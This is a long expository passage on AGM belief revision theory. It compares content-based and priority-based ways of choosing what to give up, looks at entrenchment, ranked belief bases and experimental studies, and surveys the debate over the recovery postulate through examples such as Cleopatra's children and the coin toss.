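This is close to the Harper identity. *Parallel Belief Contraction via Order Aggregation* explains the idea behind the identity: giving up p means becoming open to the possibility that p is false, so the agent should drop exactly the beliefs it would lose if it came to think that p was false.

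Conditional beliefs, meaning beliefs about what the agent would accept after a revision, also contain the same information as the ordering of worlds. Two of Abe's conditional beliefs determine his whole ordering. He believes that if only one of Ms Smith and the party supports the subsidy, it is Ms Smith, which puts w3 nearer than w2. He also believes that if she does not vote for it, the party still backs it, which puts w2 nearer than w4.

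Bonanno's K contains only factual sentences, not these conditionals. This avoids a problem that Gärdenfors discovered in the 1980s. If K has to contain "if p, then q" exactly when the agent would believe q after revising by p, only trivial methods of revision are possible.

Bonanno also argues that recovery is natural on this reading, because an agent who stops supposing that p is false returns to its original beliefs. This seems right for suppositions, but Bonanno introduces contraction with a different kind of case, in which a prosecutor believes that a defendant is guilty because of a confession, then discovers that the confession was extorted and becomes undecided. The prosecutor has lost evidence and has no supposition to withdraw. Bonanno accepts that recovery may be questionable when contraction is an actual change of belief like this one.

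### Same contractions, different reasons

The theorems show that a ranking of remainders, an entrenchment ordering and a system of spheres can all produce the same contractions, so objections to one often apply to the others. For any two worlds outside [K], nested spheres either rank one above the other or treat them as tied. No system of spheres can therefore represent Eve, who cannot compare all her remainders. Switching from sentences to worlds does not answer Doyle's objection that agents have no complete ordering.

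Which ordering is easiest to justify is a separate question. Rott finds it more natural to rank sentences than sets of sentences, but thinks the rationale for partial meet contraction is easier to understand than the one for entrenchment-based contraction. Using spheres, one can explain the entrenchment comparison between p and p∨q without mentioning remainders, which helps make its rationale clearer.

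But the theorems only compare what agents give up, and agents can give up the same beliefs for different reasons. Suppose Grace, a journalist, has the same beliefs as Abe and ranks the three remainders in the same order. Abe puts Cn(q) first because he trusts Ms Smith's promise, while Grace puts it first because she is writing about how Ms Smith will vote, and that remainder answers her question. She puts Cn(p) second because the party's position would be the next most useful thing to know. Whichever sentence they give up, Abe and Grace keep the same beliefs.

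Suppose they both learn that Ms Smith has broken several promises to vote for subsidies. They might still expect her to vote for this one, but Abe has less reason to rank w3 as the nearest alternative. Grace's reason for preferring Cn(q) is unaffected, because her article is still about the vote. If her editor asks her to write about the party instead, Grace has a reason to change her ranking but Abe doesn't. Rott's translation assigns them the same entrenchment levels before these changes, although Grace's do not depend on how reliable she thinks the promise is.

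## Choosing by content or by priority

Abe and Grace rank the three remainders in the same order, but by different standards. Grace chooses by content. She compares what she would lose under each option and prefers the option that gives up the least value. Abe chooses by priority, following a ranking of how much he trusted his beliefs before any of them came into doubt.

These labels are not standard. Rott's *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision* describes two versions of a principle of informational economy. In one, an agent should change its beliefs as little as possible, and in the other, it should give up its least entrenched beliefs. Other writers conflate the two. Rott quotes Darwiche and Pearl, who call minimal change the hallmark of the AGM postulates, and Boutilier, who says a hallmark of AGM is that agents give up a belief only when there is no less entrenched candidate.

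Rott thinks the two standards are distinct ideas, despite the equivalence theorems of the last section. He also thinks that AGM agents do not really follow either of them.

### Every remainder loses the same amount

The simplest way to compare losses is by inclusion, where one result is better than another if it keeps everything the other keeps and more. This rules out some bad contractions, such as giving up every belief when giving up one would be enough. But it cannot help an agent choose between remainders. If one remainder of K by p included another, the smaller one would not be as large as possible, so it would not be a remainder.

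Counting the sentences each remainder keeps does not help to choose between remainders either. In a finite language, every remainder keeps exactly half of the sentences in K (counting equivalent sentences once), because each adds exactly one world to those that satisfy K.

A difference might appear once each agent has completed the revision by adding ¬p. We can then count the old beliefs each agent has lost and the new ones it has gained.

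| Agent | Old beliefs lost | New beliefs gained | Total changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abe | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Bob | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Carol | 6 | 2 | 8 |

Carol, who suspended judgment about Ms Smith's vote, lost more than the others but also gained less, and the totals are the same.

Rott proves that inclusion cannot separate revisions like these in any language. If an agent who believes p learns ¬p, then of any two consistent belief sets it could end up with, at least one contains a sentence r that the other lacks. The set with r keeps the old belief p∨r, which the other set has to drop, because p∨r and ¬p together imply r. But the set with r also contains the new belief ¬p∧r, which the other set does not. Each set therefore differs from K in a way the other doesn't, so neither is closer to K.

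If "change as little as possible" means that no alternative is closer to K, every revision qualifies. If it means keeping only what all those revisions share, the agent ends up believing only the consequences of the new sentence. Schulte (2001), in *Minimal Belief Change and the Pareto Principle*, defines minimal change using Pareto-optimality, a decision-theoretic standard on which an option is acceptable if no alternative improves on it in one respect without being worse in another. The three postulates that characterize this kind of revision are together weaker than the AGM postulates.

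Rott shows that counting only the loss of true beliefs makes things worse. Suppose Abe has no opinion about whether it will rain (r), and that it will rain. His old belief p∨r is then true, and after learning ¬p he can keep it only by coming to believe r. If it will not rain, his old belief p∨¬r is true, and he can keep it only by coming to believe ¬r. To lose as few true beliefs as possible, Abe would have to form a correct opinion on every question.

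### Measuring content in bits

Inclusion and counting treat all worlds alike. Straccia and Casini (2024), in *Belief Change based on Knowledge Measures*, weight the worlds by probability instead. They use the idea from information theory that a message is more informative the less probable it was, and they require a measure of content to meet three conditions:

- Logical truths have zero content, and contradictions have infinite content.
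- A less probable sentence has more content than a more probable one.
- If two sentences are probabilistically independent, the content of their conjunction is the sum of their contents.

Only one measure meets all three conditions, apart from the choice of unit. This measure defines the content of a sentence s, in bits, as −log₂ P(s), where P(s) is the total probability of the worlds in which s is true. The information lost in a contraction is the content of the old beliefs minus the content of the new ones.

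Suppose Abe gives w1 a probability of 8/16, w3 a probability of 4/16, w2 a probability of 3/16 and w4 a probability of 1/16. This is the same order in which he ranked the worlds before. He could then give up p in three ways:

| Result | Worlds | Probability | Content | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cn(q) | w1, w3 | 12/16 | 0.42 bits | 0.58 bits |
| Cn(p↔q) | w1, w4 | 9/16 | 0.83 bits | 0.17 bits |
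| Cn(p→q) | w1, w3, w4 | 13/16 | 0.30 bits | 0.70 bits |

The measure breaks the tie between the two remainders, but it unexpectedly favors Cn(p↔q), which is Bob's result. If Abe wanted to lose as little information as possible, he would choose this remainder and so admit w4, where neither the party nor Ms Smith supports the subsidy, although he thinks w3 is four times as probable. This happens whenever content is measured by improbability, because the remainder with the most content is the one that admits the least probable world.

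Straccia and Casini therefore do the opposite. Their agent considers only remainders and selects those with the least content, which are the least surprising. If several tie, it keeps what they have in common. In one of their examples, an agent believes that an animal is a bird and that it flies, then gives up the second belief. The animal might be a flightless penguin (probability 0.15), a flightless ostrich (0.2) or some other flightless bird (0.2). The last two tie, so the agent admits both possibilities and loses about 1.1 bits. Admitting only the penguin would have lost about 0.5 bits.

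This rule gives sensible results, but it does not always choose the option that loses the least content. Inclusion determines which remainders are available, and the agent's prior view of which worlds are probable determines the choice between them. The rule must be restricted to remainders because it would otherwise choose Cn(∅), the least surprising set of beliefs, which has no content.

Straccia and Casini also prove that every contraction satisfying the AGM postulates, including the two supplementary ones, results from their rule under some probability distribution. The proof starts from the agent's ranking of worlds and assigns lower probabilities to worlds that are farther away. So the measure does not favour any AGM contraction over the others. It expresses in numbers a ranking the agent must already have, and it also gives the amount of information each contraction loses.

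### Damped informational value

Levi also rejects the idea that agents should minimize the loss of information. In Arló-Costa's account, Levi's agent instead minimizes the loss of informational value. A larger belief set can never have less value than a smaller one it includes, but it may have the same value, because the extra information may be useless. Whether information is useful depends on the question the agent is investigating. Grace, for example, values remainders by what they contribute to her article. Doyle similarly doubts AGM's assumption that believing more is always better, calling it "generally plausible but occasionally dubious".

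A natural starting point for measuring value is an older measure of content, 1 − P(s), but it handles ties poorly. Suppose all four worlds are equally probable. Then the remainders Cn(q) and Cn(p↔q) each have probability 1/2 and content 1/2. Carol selects both and keeps their intersection, Cn(p→q), which has probability 3/4 and content only 1/4. By this measure she has made a mistake, because she could have kept twice as much content by picking either remainder at random. But suspending judgment between equally good options seems reasonable.

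Levi's solution is to change how value combines. In its strongest form, his rule is that the intersection of two contractions is worth as much as the less valuable of them:

V(X∩Y) = min(V(X), V(Y))

A measure that obeys such a rule is called damped informational value. If Cn(q) and Cn(p↔q) have equal value, then Cn(p→q) has the same value. Carol therefore loses no value by suspending judgment, which gives her a justification that minimizing the loss of information could not.

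However, the rule can allow someone to give up more than she needs to. Suppose Grace gives Cn(q) a value of 3, Cn(p) a value of 2 and Cn(p↔q) a value of 1. When she gives up q, her best option is to keep Cn(p), which is worth 2. But the intersection of Cn(p) and Cn(q), which is Cn(p∨q), is also worth 2. Grace could therefore stop believing that the party backs the subsidy, for no reason connected with her doubt about q, without any loss in measured value. Levi accepts contractions that lose more than AGM allows, and he rejects recovery.

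It is also doubtful whether damped value still measures content. Once Grace has assigned a value to each remainder, the minimum rule fixes the value of every intersection of remainders, however many beliefs the intersection loses. Grace is left with a ranking of remainders, as Abe is, and it works like any other ranking even though her reasons for it concern the value of information.

### Ranked belief bases

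An agent who chooses by priority needs a ranking, which Nebel (1992), in *Syntax-Based Approaches to Belief Revision*, obtains from a belief base whose sentences are sorted into classes by importance. To remove a sentence, the agent keeps as much of the most important class as it can without the kept sentences implying the one to be removed. It then adds as much as it can from each lower class in turn, under the same condition. If this can produce several sets, the agent keeps only what follows from every one of them.

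Nebel's example is an interrogation. A suspect says that he went to the beach to swim (b). You saw that the sun was shining (s), and you firmly believe that anyone who swims at the beach in the sun gets a tan (t). You therefore expect the suspect to have a tan, but he has none. Your base has three classes:

1. (b∧s)→t, the rule about tanning
2. s, your own observation
3. b, the suspect's statement

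To remove t, you keep the rule and then s, because together they do not imply t. You can't also keep b, because all three sentences imply t. After adding ¬t, you conclude that the suspect lied. If you had trusted him more than your own eyes, you would have kept b and concluded that the sun was not shining. If all three sentences had been in a single class, there would have been three equally good ways to remove t, and you would have ended up believing only that he has no tan and that he went to the beach or the sun was shining.

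Computer scientists had used priorities like these since the early 1980s, when Fagin, Ullman and Vardi distinguished facts in a database from the rules the data must obey. Two classes are often too few, because some rules are less certain than others. Nebel notes that the rule that an object can be in only one place at a time is beyond question, while the rule that a room gets stuffy when its ventilation is blocked can fail if someone opens a window.

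A base can also explain why Abe and Bob choose differently. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the example, Abe's base is {p, q} and Bob's is {p, p↔q}. These bases have the same consequences, so both agents have the belief set K. Doyle gives Nebel's rule for turning a base into a selection function. When all the basic beliefs are in one class, the function selects a remainder unless another available remainder keeps all the same basic beliefs and at least one more.

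| Remainder | Abe's basic beliefs in it | Bob's basic beliefs in it |
|---|---|---|
| Cn(q) | q | none |
| Cn(p) | p | p |
| Cn(p↔q) | none | p↔q |

When the agents give up p, they have to choose between Cn(q) and Cn(p↔q). Abe selects Cn(q) and Bob selects Cn(p↔q), because each selects the only one that contains any of his remaining basic beliefs. In the earlier sections, we had to stipulate these selections.

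The base {p, q} doesn't by itself determine all of Abe's choices. If he gives up p∧q, he can keep p or q but not both. If p and q are in the same class, he selects both Cn(p) and Cn(q) and so keeps only p∨q. If he puts q in a higher class than p, he selects only Cn(q). He then prefers Cn(q) to Cn(p) and Cn(p) to Cn(p↔q), which is the same ordering of remainders that his entrenchment ordering produced.

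Ranked bases therefore reduce the information an agent needs. An agent with settled opinions on 20 independent questions, and no others, could rank those 20 opinions and derive the whole ordering of remainders from that ranking, instead of ranking more than a million sentences by entrenchment. But when several basic beliefs share a class, Nebel's rule may leave some remainders incomparable, and the agent can then violate conjunctive inclusion, as Eve did.

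The main objection to bases is that the result depends on how the agent's beliefs are divided into sentences. Nebel quotes Winslett's complaint that such methods have a "morbid sensitivity to the syntax of the description of the world". Suppose Carol read in a newspaper that the party backs the subsidy and Ms Smith will vote for it, and stores this as the single basic belief p∧q. When she gives up p, neither remainder contains p∧q, so she selects both and no longer has an opinion about Ms Smith's vote. Her base has the same consequences as {p, q}, but she keeps less than Abe does.

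Nebel replies that the choice between two bases with the same consequences reflects which sentences the agent considers more valuable or better justified, not just how they are worded. That seems right in Carol's case, because everything she believes about the subsidy comes from a single report, and once part of it is in doubt she has no separate reason to trust the rest. The reply is less convincing when the division into sentences is an accident of how someone typed them into a database. Treating all the sentences in K as equally important basic beliefs doesn't solve the problem, because Nebel's rule then selects every remainder, and after the revision the agent believes only what follows from the new information.

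### What does entrenchment measure?

Gärdenfors explained epistemic entrenchment partly in terms of content, although it looks like a form of priority because it is a ranking that an agent has before giving anything up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his idea was that an agent should give up the beliefs with the least explanatory power and informational value, and so should generally keep laws of nature rather than single facts.

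Suppose a physicist believes that all copper conducts electricity and that a certain wire is copper. She therefore expects the wire to conduct, but it does not. If the law is more entrenched for her than the beliefs that the wire is copper and that it conducts, she keeps the law and concludes that the wire is not copper. The postulates for entrenchment allow this ranking, because the law alone implies neither that the wire is copper nor that it conducts.

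But the law does imply that if this wire is copper, it conducts. By dominance, a sentence is never more entrenched than its consequences, so this conditional must be at least as entrenched as the law, although it explains almost nothing. In Abe's ordering, p∧q has more content than any other belief but is at the lowest level, while the logical truths have no content and are at the top. Entrenchment therefore cannot be the amount of content in a sentence. Rott notes that preferences between sets of sentences, unlike entrenchment, seem to allow a reading in terms of content, because a set is always at least as good as any smaller set it includes.

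Gärdenfors's idea still works if we measure what the agent would lose by giving up a sentence rather than what the sentence contains. The physicist cannot give up "if this wire is copper, it conducts" without also giving up the law. She therefore loses at least as much by giving up the conditional as by giving up the law, so on this reading we should expect dominance.

Under Rott's translation, the entrenchment of each of Grace's beliefs measures how much value to her article she must lose to give it up. Abe's entrenchment ordering is based on trust instead, and both orderings are compatible with the five postulates.

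Even an agent like Abe can give up a belief while keeping a less entrenched one, so "give up the least entrenched beliefs" does not accurately describe what entrenchment does. Abe's beliefs p (level 1) and p→q (level 2) together imply q, so when he gives up q he must give up at least one of them. He keeps p and gives up p→q, even though p→q is more entrenched. Rott proves that a pair like this exists whenever the belief that the new information contradicts is not among the agent's least entrenched beliefs and the agent keeps something besides the consequences of that information.

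p→q has to go because it implies q together with p∨q, as well as with p, and it is less entrenched than p∨q. Abe's belief p then follows from p∨q and q→p, which both survive. The slogan holds when an agent gives up a conjunction and has to choose between its two conjuncts, because that is how entrenchment is defined. It fails when we apply it to any group of beliefs that implies the sentence being given up.

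### A lottery with 1,000 tickets

If entrenchment is not content, probability is another candidate because it also satisfies dominance, as a sentence is never more probable than its consequences. But probability and entrenchment treat conjunctions differently, as we have seen, and a lottery shows how much the two can differ.

Suppose an agent believes that exactly one of 1,000 tickets will win and that each has an equal chance. For each ticket, the sentence "this ticket loses" is 99.9% probable, but the conjunction of all 1,000 sentences is false, since one ticket will win.

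The agent's beliefs are consistent, so it does not believe the conjunction of the 1,000 sentences of the form "ticket n will lose". That conjunction is therefore at the bottom of the entrenchment ordering. A conjunction is as entrenched as its least entrenched conjunct, so at least one of the sentences must be at the bottom too. The agent has no reason to treat any ticket differently from the others, so all the sentences should be there. The agent therefore does not believe that any particular ticket will lose. Yet it may well believe that Ms Smith will vote for the subsidy, although it would put the probability of that at only 95%.

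This is compatible with Straccia and Casini's result that every AGM contraction results from some probability distribution, because their agent compares the probabilities of single worlds, not of sentences. The entrenchment of a belief depends on the most probable world in which it is false, while its probability depends on the total probability of all such worlds. Suppose one belief is false in a single world with a probability of 10%, and another is false in ten other worlds with a probability of 3% each. The first belief is 90% probable and the second 70%. If the agent has to give up their conjunction, it will admit the 10% world as possible, and so lose the more probable belief and keep the other.

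### Do people give up rules or facts?

Gärdenfors suggested that laws should outrank single facts, but the opposite ranking is also plausible. Elio and Pelletier (1997) describe both views in *Belief Change as Propositional Update*. The case for laws is that a regularity may summarize long experience, and scientists routinely discard a measurement that does not fit one. The case for facts is that we can be most certain of observations, while a generalization is only a hypothesis that we should suspect when its predictions fail.

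To find out what people do, Elio and Pelletier gave 120 students at the University of Alberta a rule, a fact and the conclusion that follows from them, and then told them that the conclusion was false. Half the students saw problems stated in letters and nonsense syllables, and half saw science fiction. In one problem, any ancient ruin with a protective force field is inhabited by aliens called Pylons, and the tallest ruin is not inhabited by Pylons. It follows that the tallest ruin has no force field, but the students then learn that it has one. They had to choose one of three responses:

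- Keep the rule and reverse the fact.
- Reject the rule and become uncertain about the fact.
- Reject the rule and keep the fact.

The students generally preferred to reject the rule. This tendency appeared across the first three experiments and was stronger when the problems had a story. But two of the three possible responses in this experiment reject the rule, so students who chose at random would have rejected it two-thirds of the time.

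Politzer and Carles (2001), in *Belief Revision and Uncertain Reasoning*, used a more balanced set of responses. They gave 80 business students in Paris four problems about a space flight. Each problem had two premises, attributed to two different people, and an indisputable fact that contradicted the conclusion. The students could deny or merely doubt either premise, or write their own response.

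Two of the four arguments contained a conditional. The other two had the same structure but used "P or Q" or "not both P and Q" in its place. These are the numbers of students who mainly revised each premise:

| Compound premise | Simple premise | Revised the compound premise | Revised the simple premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| If P then Q | P | 37 | 21 |
| If P then Q | not Q | 48 | 15 |
| P or Q | not P | 37 | 24 |
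| Not both P and Q | P | 46 | 18 |

The pattern is similar in all four rows, although the difference for "P or Q" was not quite statistically significant. The students were more willing to give up a compound premise than a simple one, whether or not it stated a rule, which suggests that they were not treating conditionals specially.

The students also preferred doubt to denial, choosing to doubt a premise 77.8% of the time and to deny one only 16.6% of the time. Politzer and Carles take this as support for the view that belief comes in degrees. The result is hard to fit into AGM. A student who still believes P and accepts that Q is false is committed to rejecting the conditional "if P then Q" as classical logic understands it. The student can merely doubt the conditional only by also doubting P. The students may have understood the rule as allowing exceptions, or they may have held P with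 less than full confidence, but a belief set can't express either possibility.

Elio and Pelletier's last two experiments, which bear on the content standard, tested four formal definitions of minimal change. The students did not follow any of them. In an example that Politzer and Carles describe, the students first learn that four sentences P, Q, R and S are either all true or all false, and then that P is true but R and S are false. The smallest change is to start from "all false" and reverse only P, which leaves Q false, but the students tended to say that Q was uncertain.

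None of this could refute a theory of how people ought to change their beliefs, since people may reason badly. It is also only weak evidence against Gärdenfors's suggestion, which was about explanatory power. Elio (1996), in *On the epistemic entrenchment of different types of knowledge expressed as conditionals*, points out that theorists care about the kind of knowledge a conditional can express, such as a physical law, and not the conditional form itself. Students who give up a rule about Pylons that they read a minute ago may be following Gärdenfors's advice, because the rule explains very little.

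Using these experiments to measure entrenchment also has a further problem. Abe is in the same position as the students if we treat p as his fact, p→q as his rule and q as the conclusion he draws. His ordering puts the rule above the fact, but when he learns that q is false, he rejects the rule and keeps the fact, as most of the students did. An experimenter would naturally infer that he considers the rule less entrenched. To measure what Gärdenfors and Makinson had in mind, the experimenter would have to tell Abe that the rule and the fact are not both true, without mentioning q. Abe would then keep the rule and give up the fact.

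## The recovery postulate

Recovery, K ⊆ (K÷p)+p, requires that an agent who gives up p and then adds it again gets back every original belief. Partial meet contractions satisfy it because they keep p→r for every r in K. Researchers disagree about whether a rational agent should always keep these conditionals.

### The argument from minimal loss

Fermé (1999), in *Revising the AGM Postulates*, repeats an example from Hansson that fits the postulate well. A man believes he has his latchkey on him. He feels in the pocket where he usually keeps it, doesn't find it, and stops believing he has it, without concluding that he has lost it. Half a second later he finds the key and believes again that he has it. He may also have briefly stopped believing that he could get into the house without ringing the bell. That belief should come back too, and it will, as long as he never stopped believing that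 if he has his key, he can get in without ringing.

Gärdenfors defended recovery as a way of keeping the loss of information small. AGM agents do not literally minimize loss, but there is a more modest argument that an agent that violates recovery always gives up something it could have kept. Suppose that an agent gives up p, and some original belief r does not return when the agent adds p again. Then the agent must have lost p→r. It could have kept this conditional, because adding p→r to a belief set that lacks p never brings p back (by Peirce's law). Fermé and colleagues compare recovery to a conservation principle, on which an agent that adds p back regains whatever it lost.

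Neil Tennant, a critic of the AGM theory, objected that recovery does not prevent large losses. Full meet contraction satisfies recovery, and Tennant calls its result "an awful mutilation" of the original beliefs. Olsson, in *Recovering From Tennant's Attack on Recovery*, answers that Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson made the same point in 1985, and that recovery may be necessary for minimal loss without being sufficient. Olsson is right, because the argument above shows that violating recovery is wasteful, but an agent can satisfy it and still be wasteful in other ways.

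Tennant also offered a counterexample. If an agent whose belief set is Cn(p) gives up q→p, it must also give up p, since p implies q→p. According to Tennant, the agent then has only the logical truths left, and adding q→p again does not bring back p. But Cn(p) also contains p∨q, which the agent can keep and which implies p together with q→p. Tennant's result is correct only for an agent with the belief base {p}, whose other beliefs all disappear with p, and everyone already agreed that recovery fails for bases. Finally, Tennant argued that the AGM proof of recovery for maxichoice contraction contains a mistake. Olsson shows that Tennant had overlooked the assumption that a remainder is as large as possible, and the Isabelle proofs by Fouillard and colleagues confirm the theorem.

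Recovery is also why an AGM agent who gives up p adds only worlds where p is false. Adding p again then eliminates all the new worlds and leaves [K]. If the agent instead added a world v where p is true, adding p again would not eliminate v. Since v is outside [K], some original belief r is false in v, so r would not return. Fermé asks what reason an agent could have for adding worlds where p is true when it is trying to stop believing p, and each of the three best-known counterexamples to recovery provides one.

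### Cleopatra's children

The first is Hansson's, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tells it roughly as follows.

1. Helen reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son (p) and a daughter (q). She believes both, and therefore also that Cleopatra had a child (p∨q).
2. A knowledgeable friend tells her that the book is a historical novel, so she gives up p∨q.
3. She learns from a reliable source that Cleopatra did have a child, so she adds p∨q again.
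4. By recovery, she now believes again that Cleopatra had both a son and a daughter.

The last step seems wrong because the reliable source did not say whether the child was a boy or a girl, or whether there was more than one.

Helen's belief set is Cn({p, q}), so it has the same structure as Abe's. In w1 Cleopatra had both a son and a daughter, in w2 only a son, in w3 only a daughter, and in w4 neither. As before, p∨q has a single remainder, Cn(p↔q), so all 189 selection functions give the same result. Helen must still believe that Cleopatra had either both a son and a daughter or no children. This is already odd at step 2, before she learns anything from the reliable source, because she has just found out that the book is fiction and has no other reason to rule out a single child.

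Fermé reports another consequence that Reinhard Niederée noticed. Suppose the book had mentioned only a son, and Helen had no opinion about a daughter. When she gives up p∨q, recovery requires her to keep (p∨q)→p, which implies q→p. If she then learns that Cleopatra had a daughter, she has to conclude that Cleopatra also had a son, and if she learns instead that there was no son, she has to conclude that there was no daughter.

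### George and the coin

Hansson's other example is about a man called George.

1. Ivan believes that George is a mass murderer (m), and therefore that George is a criminal (c).
2. He receives information that makes him give up c. He has to give up m too, since m implies c.
3. He then learns that George is a shoplifter, which also implies c.
4. By recovery, adding c brings back m, so Ivan believes again that George is a mass murderer.

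Ivan therefore cannot come to believe that George is a shoplifter without also believing that he is a mass murderer.

Levi's example, which Spohn, in *AGM, Ranking Theory, and the Many Ways to Cope with Examples*, discusses, has the same form.

1. Kate believes that someone tossed a coin (t) and that it landed heads (h).
2. Someone raises doubts about whether the toss took place, so she gives up t, and h goes with it.
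3. Her doubts turn out to be unfounded, so she adds t again.
4. By recovery, she believes again that the coin landed heads.

Levi thinks it obvious that Kate should now have no opinion about how the coin landed.

In each example, recovery excludes a possibility that the agent has no good reason to exclude.

| Example | What the agent believes at first | Possibility that contraction adds | Possibility that recovery excludes |
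|---|---|---|---|
| Cleopatra | A son and a daughter | No children | Only a son, or only a daughter |
| George | A mass murderer | Not a criminal | A criminal but not a mass murderer |
| Coin | Heads | No toss | Tails |

These cases answer Fermé's question. Helen's reason to doubt that Cleopatra had any children is also a reason to doubt that Cleopatra had both a son and a daughter. Helen therefore has a reason to add w2 and w3, although p∨q is true in both.

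### Reasons that a belief set leaves out

Makinson replied in 1997 that the counterexamples depend on information that a belief set does not contain. In Spohn's account of this reply, Ivan believes c→m only because he believes m, which implies it, so he should give up c→m when he loses m. But K does not record Ivan's reasons for his beliefs. Makinson calls a belief set without such reasons "naked" and finds no intuitive counterexamples to recovery for naked belief sets.

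This diagnosis fits all three examples. Helen believes p↔q only because she believes p and q, and Kate believes t→h only because she believes h. It also explains why recovery works for the latchkey. The man has a separate reason to believe that if he has his key, he can get in, because he knows that the key opens the door.

If the diagnosis is correct, changing the agents' reasons should change our verdicts, and Spohn describes versions of two of the examples in which it does. In one, the only crime in question is a murder, and Ivan is sure that George either committed it or is innocent. If Ivan becomes undecided and then hears that the police have arrested George, he should conclude that George is a murderer after all. In the other, Kate has no doubt about how the coin landed but wonders whether the toss was a fake. If she learns that it was genuine, she should believe again that it came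 out heads. In both versions, the agent has a reason for the conditional that does not depend on the lost belief.

Fermé's arithmetical version of the George example shows the same thing. Someone believes that a number is divisible by 6, and therefore by 2. He gives up both beliefs, then learns that the number is divisible by 8. By recovery, he concludes that it is divisible by 24. Fermé considers this counterintuitive, but whether the conclusion is reasonable depends on where the first belief came from. If the believer found that the number was divisible by 3 by adding up its digits, he can doubt that it is even and still believe that it is divisible by 3, so he is right to conclude that it is divisible by 24. If he had only heard from a friend that the number was divisible by 6, and no longer trusts the friend, he has no reason to believe that it is divisible by 3.

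Hansson replied to Makinson's defence, in a passage Fermé quotes, that actual human beliefs always come with reasons, and that these guide our intuitions. So if there are no intuitive counterexamples to recovery for naked belief sets, there seem to be no confirming examples either. The latchkey example no longer supports the postulate, since we judge it by the man's reasons too. In *Recovery and epistemic residue*, Hansson accepts recovery for belief sets only as a useful oversimplification, not as a standard that agents should try to meet.

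Spohn concludes instead that it makes little sense to study contraction with naked belief sets, because contraction depends on information they lack. AGM theorists already add some of this information with a selection function, but that does not help Helen, who has only one remainder to select.

In *Counterexamples to recovery and the filtering condition* (2003), Levi rejects Makinson's defence altogether and argues that recovery fails even for naked belief sets. His reason is again that extra information may be worthless. If "if someone tossed the coin, it landed heads" has no value to Kate once she doubts the toss, she loses nothing of value by giving it up. This is a good objection to the argument from minimal loss, which assumes that giving up a conditional always loses something of value. It is less effective against Makinson, because K contains neither Kate's reasons for her beliefs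 nor their value to her.

### Giving up more than one sentence

Glaister (2000), in *Recovery Recovered*, argues that the counterexamples to recovery misdescribe what the agent gives up. People who say they no longer believe a sentence often mean to give up more than that sentence, and context determines how much more. When Helen learns that the book is a novel, she gives up everything it told her about Cleopatra's children. Her new belief set is therefore not K÷(p∨q), so recovery does not require p and q to return when she adds p∨q.

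For this reply to work, Helen must also give up p↔q, the belief that either both are true or neither is. Adding only p and q to the list of beliefs she gives up is not enough, because she loses both anyway when she gives up p∨q. Nobody would mention p↔q as a belief they were abandoning, but Helen believed it only because of the book.

She can also reach the right result by giving up the sentences one at a time in the right order. Suppose that she finds it easier to imagine that the novelist invented one of the children than both, so w2 and w3 are nearer than w4, and that this ordering does not change.

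| Step | World added | What she still believes |
|---|---|---|
| Give up "she had a son" | w3 | She had a daughter |
| Give up "she had a daughter" | w2 | She had a child |
| Give up "she had a child" | w4 | Only logical truths |

If she then learns that Cleopatra had a child, she will have no opinion about whether it was a son or a daughter. Each step satisfies recovery, since adding the sentence back would restore what she believed just before that step. If she instead first gives up "Cleopatra had a child", she loses all three beliefs at once. The other two steps then change nothing, and she is left with p↔q.

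Spohn explains the George example in a similar way. George could be a murderer, a lesser criminal or not a criminal, and these possibilities form a scale. Someone who thinks he is a murderer will normally find it easier to believe that he is a lesser criminal than that he is innocent. Giving up c alone leaves Ivan with only the two ends of the scale. So if a district attorney announces that there is no evidence that George is a criminal, listeners understand "let alone a murderer". They give up m first, which adds the middle of the scale, and then c. When they later hear that the police have arrested him, they believe only that he is a criminal.

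This explanation does not extend to the coin, because tails is not between heads and no toss. Spohn appeals to presupposition instead. Describing the result of a toss presupposes that there was one, and Spohn suggests a rule that someone who withdraws a presupposition must also explicitly withdraw whatever depends on it. The rule does not seem to apply when the dependent belief has a part that can stand alone. "Jim quit smoking" combines "Jim used to smoke" with "Jim does not smoke now". If we come to doubt that he ever smoked, we can still believe that he does not smoke now, and once the doubt is gone we should believe again that he quit. Spohn thinks the coin is like "John won the race", which has no such part, because if there was no race, it is unclear what John is supposed to have done.

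Glaister's approach is convincing for the Cleopatra and George examples. Learning that the book is a novel casts doubt on everything in it, and if there is no evidence that George committed any crime, there is none that he committed murder. So we can tell, without assuming recovery, that the agent should give up more than one sentence. The coin example is more difficult because the only doubt is whether the toss took place, and Spohn's rule comes close to restating the intuition that h should not return. If we could redescribe every apparent violation of recovery as the removal of several sentences, no example could count against recovery.

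In a review of *Recovery recovered*, Makinson suggests that Glaister's reply and his own may have something in common. When someone says they are giving up a belief, the context may show that they also mean to give up everything that depends on it. Glaister's reply then needs the same information as Makinson's, because only the agent's reasons determine which beliefs depend on which. Makinson's reply is more basic, and it also covers the coin example, since Kate believes t→h only because of h.

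Chopra, Ghose and Meyer's *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery* proposes a different test, on which recovery should hold when both pieces of information come from the same source, but need not hold otherwise. If the person who told Helen that Cleopatra had no children later says that she did, Helen no longer has a reason to doubt her original beliefs, so they should return. This test is nearly right, but Helen's beliefs should return only if the new information removes her reason for doubting them, and information from the same source does not always do that. Her friend might say that the book is a novel and then mention that Cleopatra did have a child, but Helen should not start trusting the novel again.

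### One contraction for each revision

A withdrawal is an operation that satisfies closure, success, inclusion, vacuity and extensionality, but not necessarily recovery. Two withdrawals are revision-equivalent if they produce the same revisions under the Levi identity. Makinson proved in *On the status of the postulate of recovery* (1987) that every class of revision-equivalent withdrawals contains exactly one that satisfies recovery, and that this one keeps the most beliefs.

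To revise by ¬p, an agent first gives up p and then adds ¬p, which eliminates every world where p is true. The revision therefore depends only on which worlds the agent added in the first step where p is false. Adding worlds where p is true as well would not change it. Among the withdrawals that produce the same revisions, only one adds no worlds where p is true, and that is the one that satisfies recovery. It keeps the most beliefs because it adds the fewest worlds.

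If we do not require recovery, giving up p in the example of the party and the subsidy can result in any of six belief sets, which form three pairs.

| Worlds added where p is false | Result with recovery | Result without recovery | Beliefs after learning ¬p |
|---|---|---|---|
| w3 | Cn(q) | Cn(p∨q) | Cn({¬p, q}) |
| w4 | Cn(p↔q) | Cn(q→p) | Cn({¬p, ¬q}) |
| w3 and w4 | Cn(p→q) | Cn(∅) | Cn(¬p) |

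The results without recovery also add w2, which makes no difference once the agent learns ¬p.

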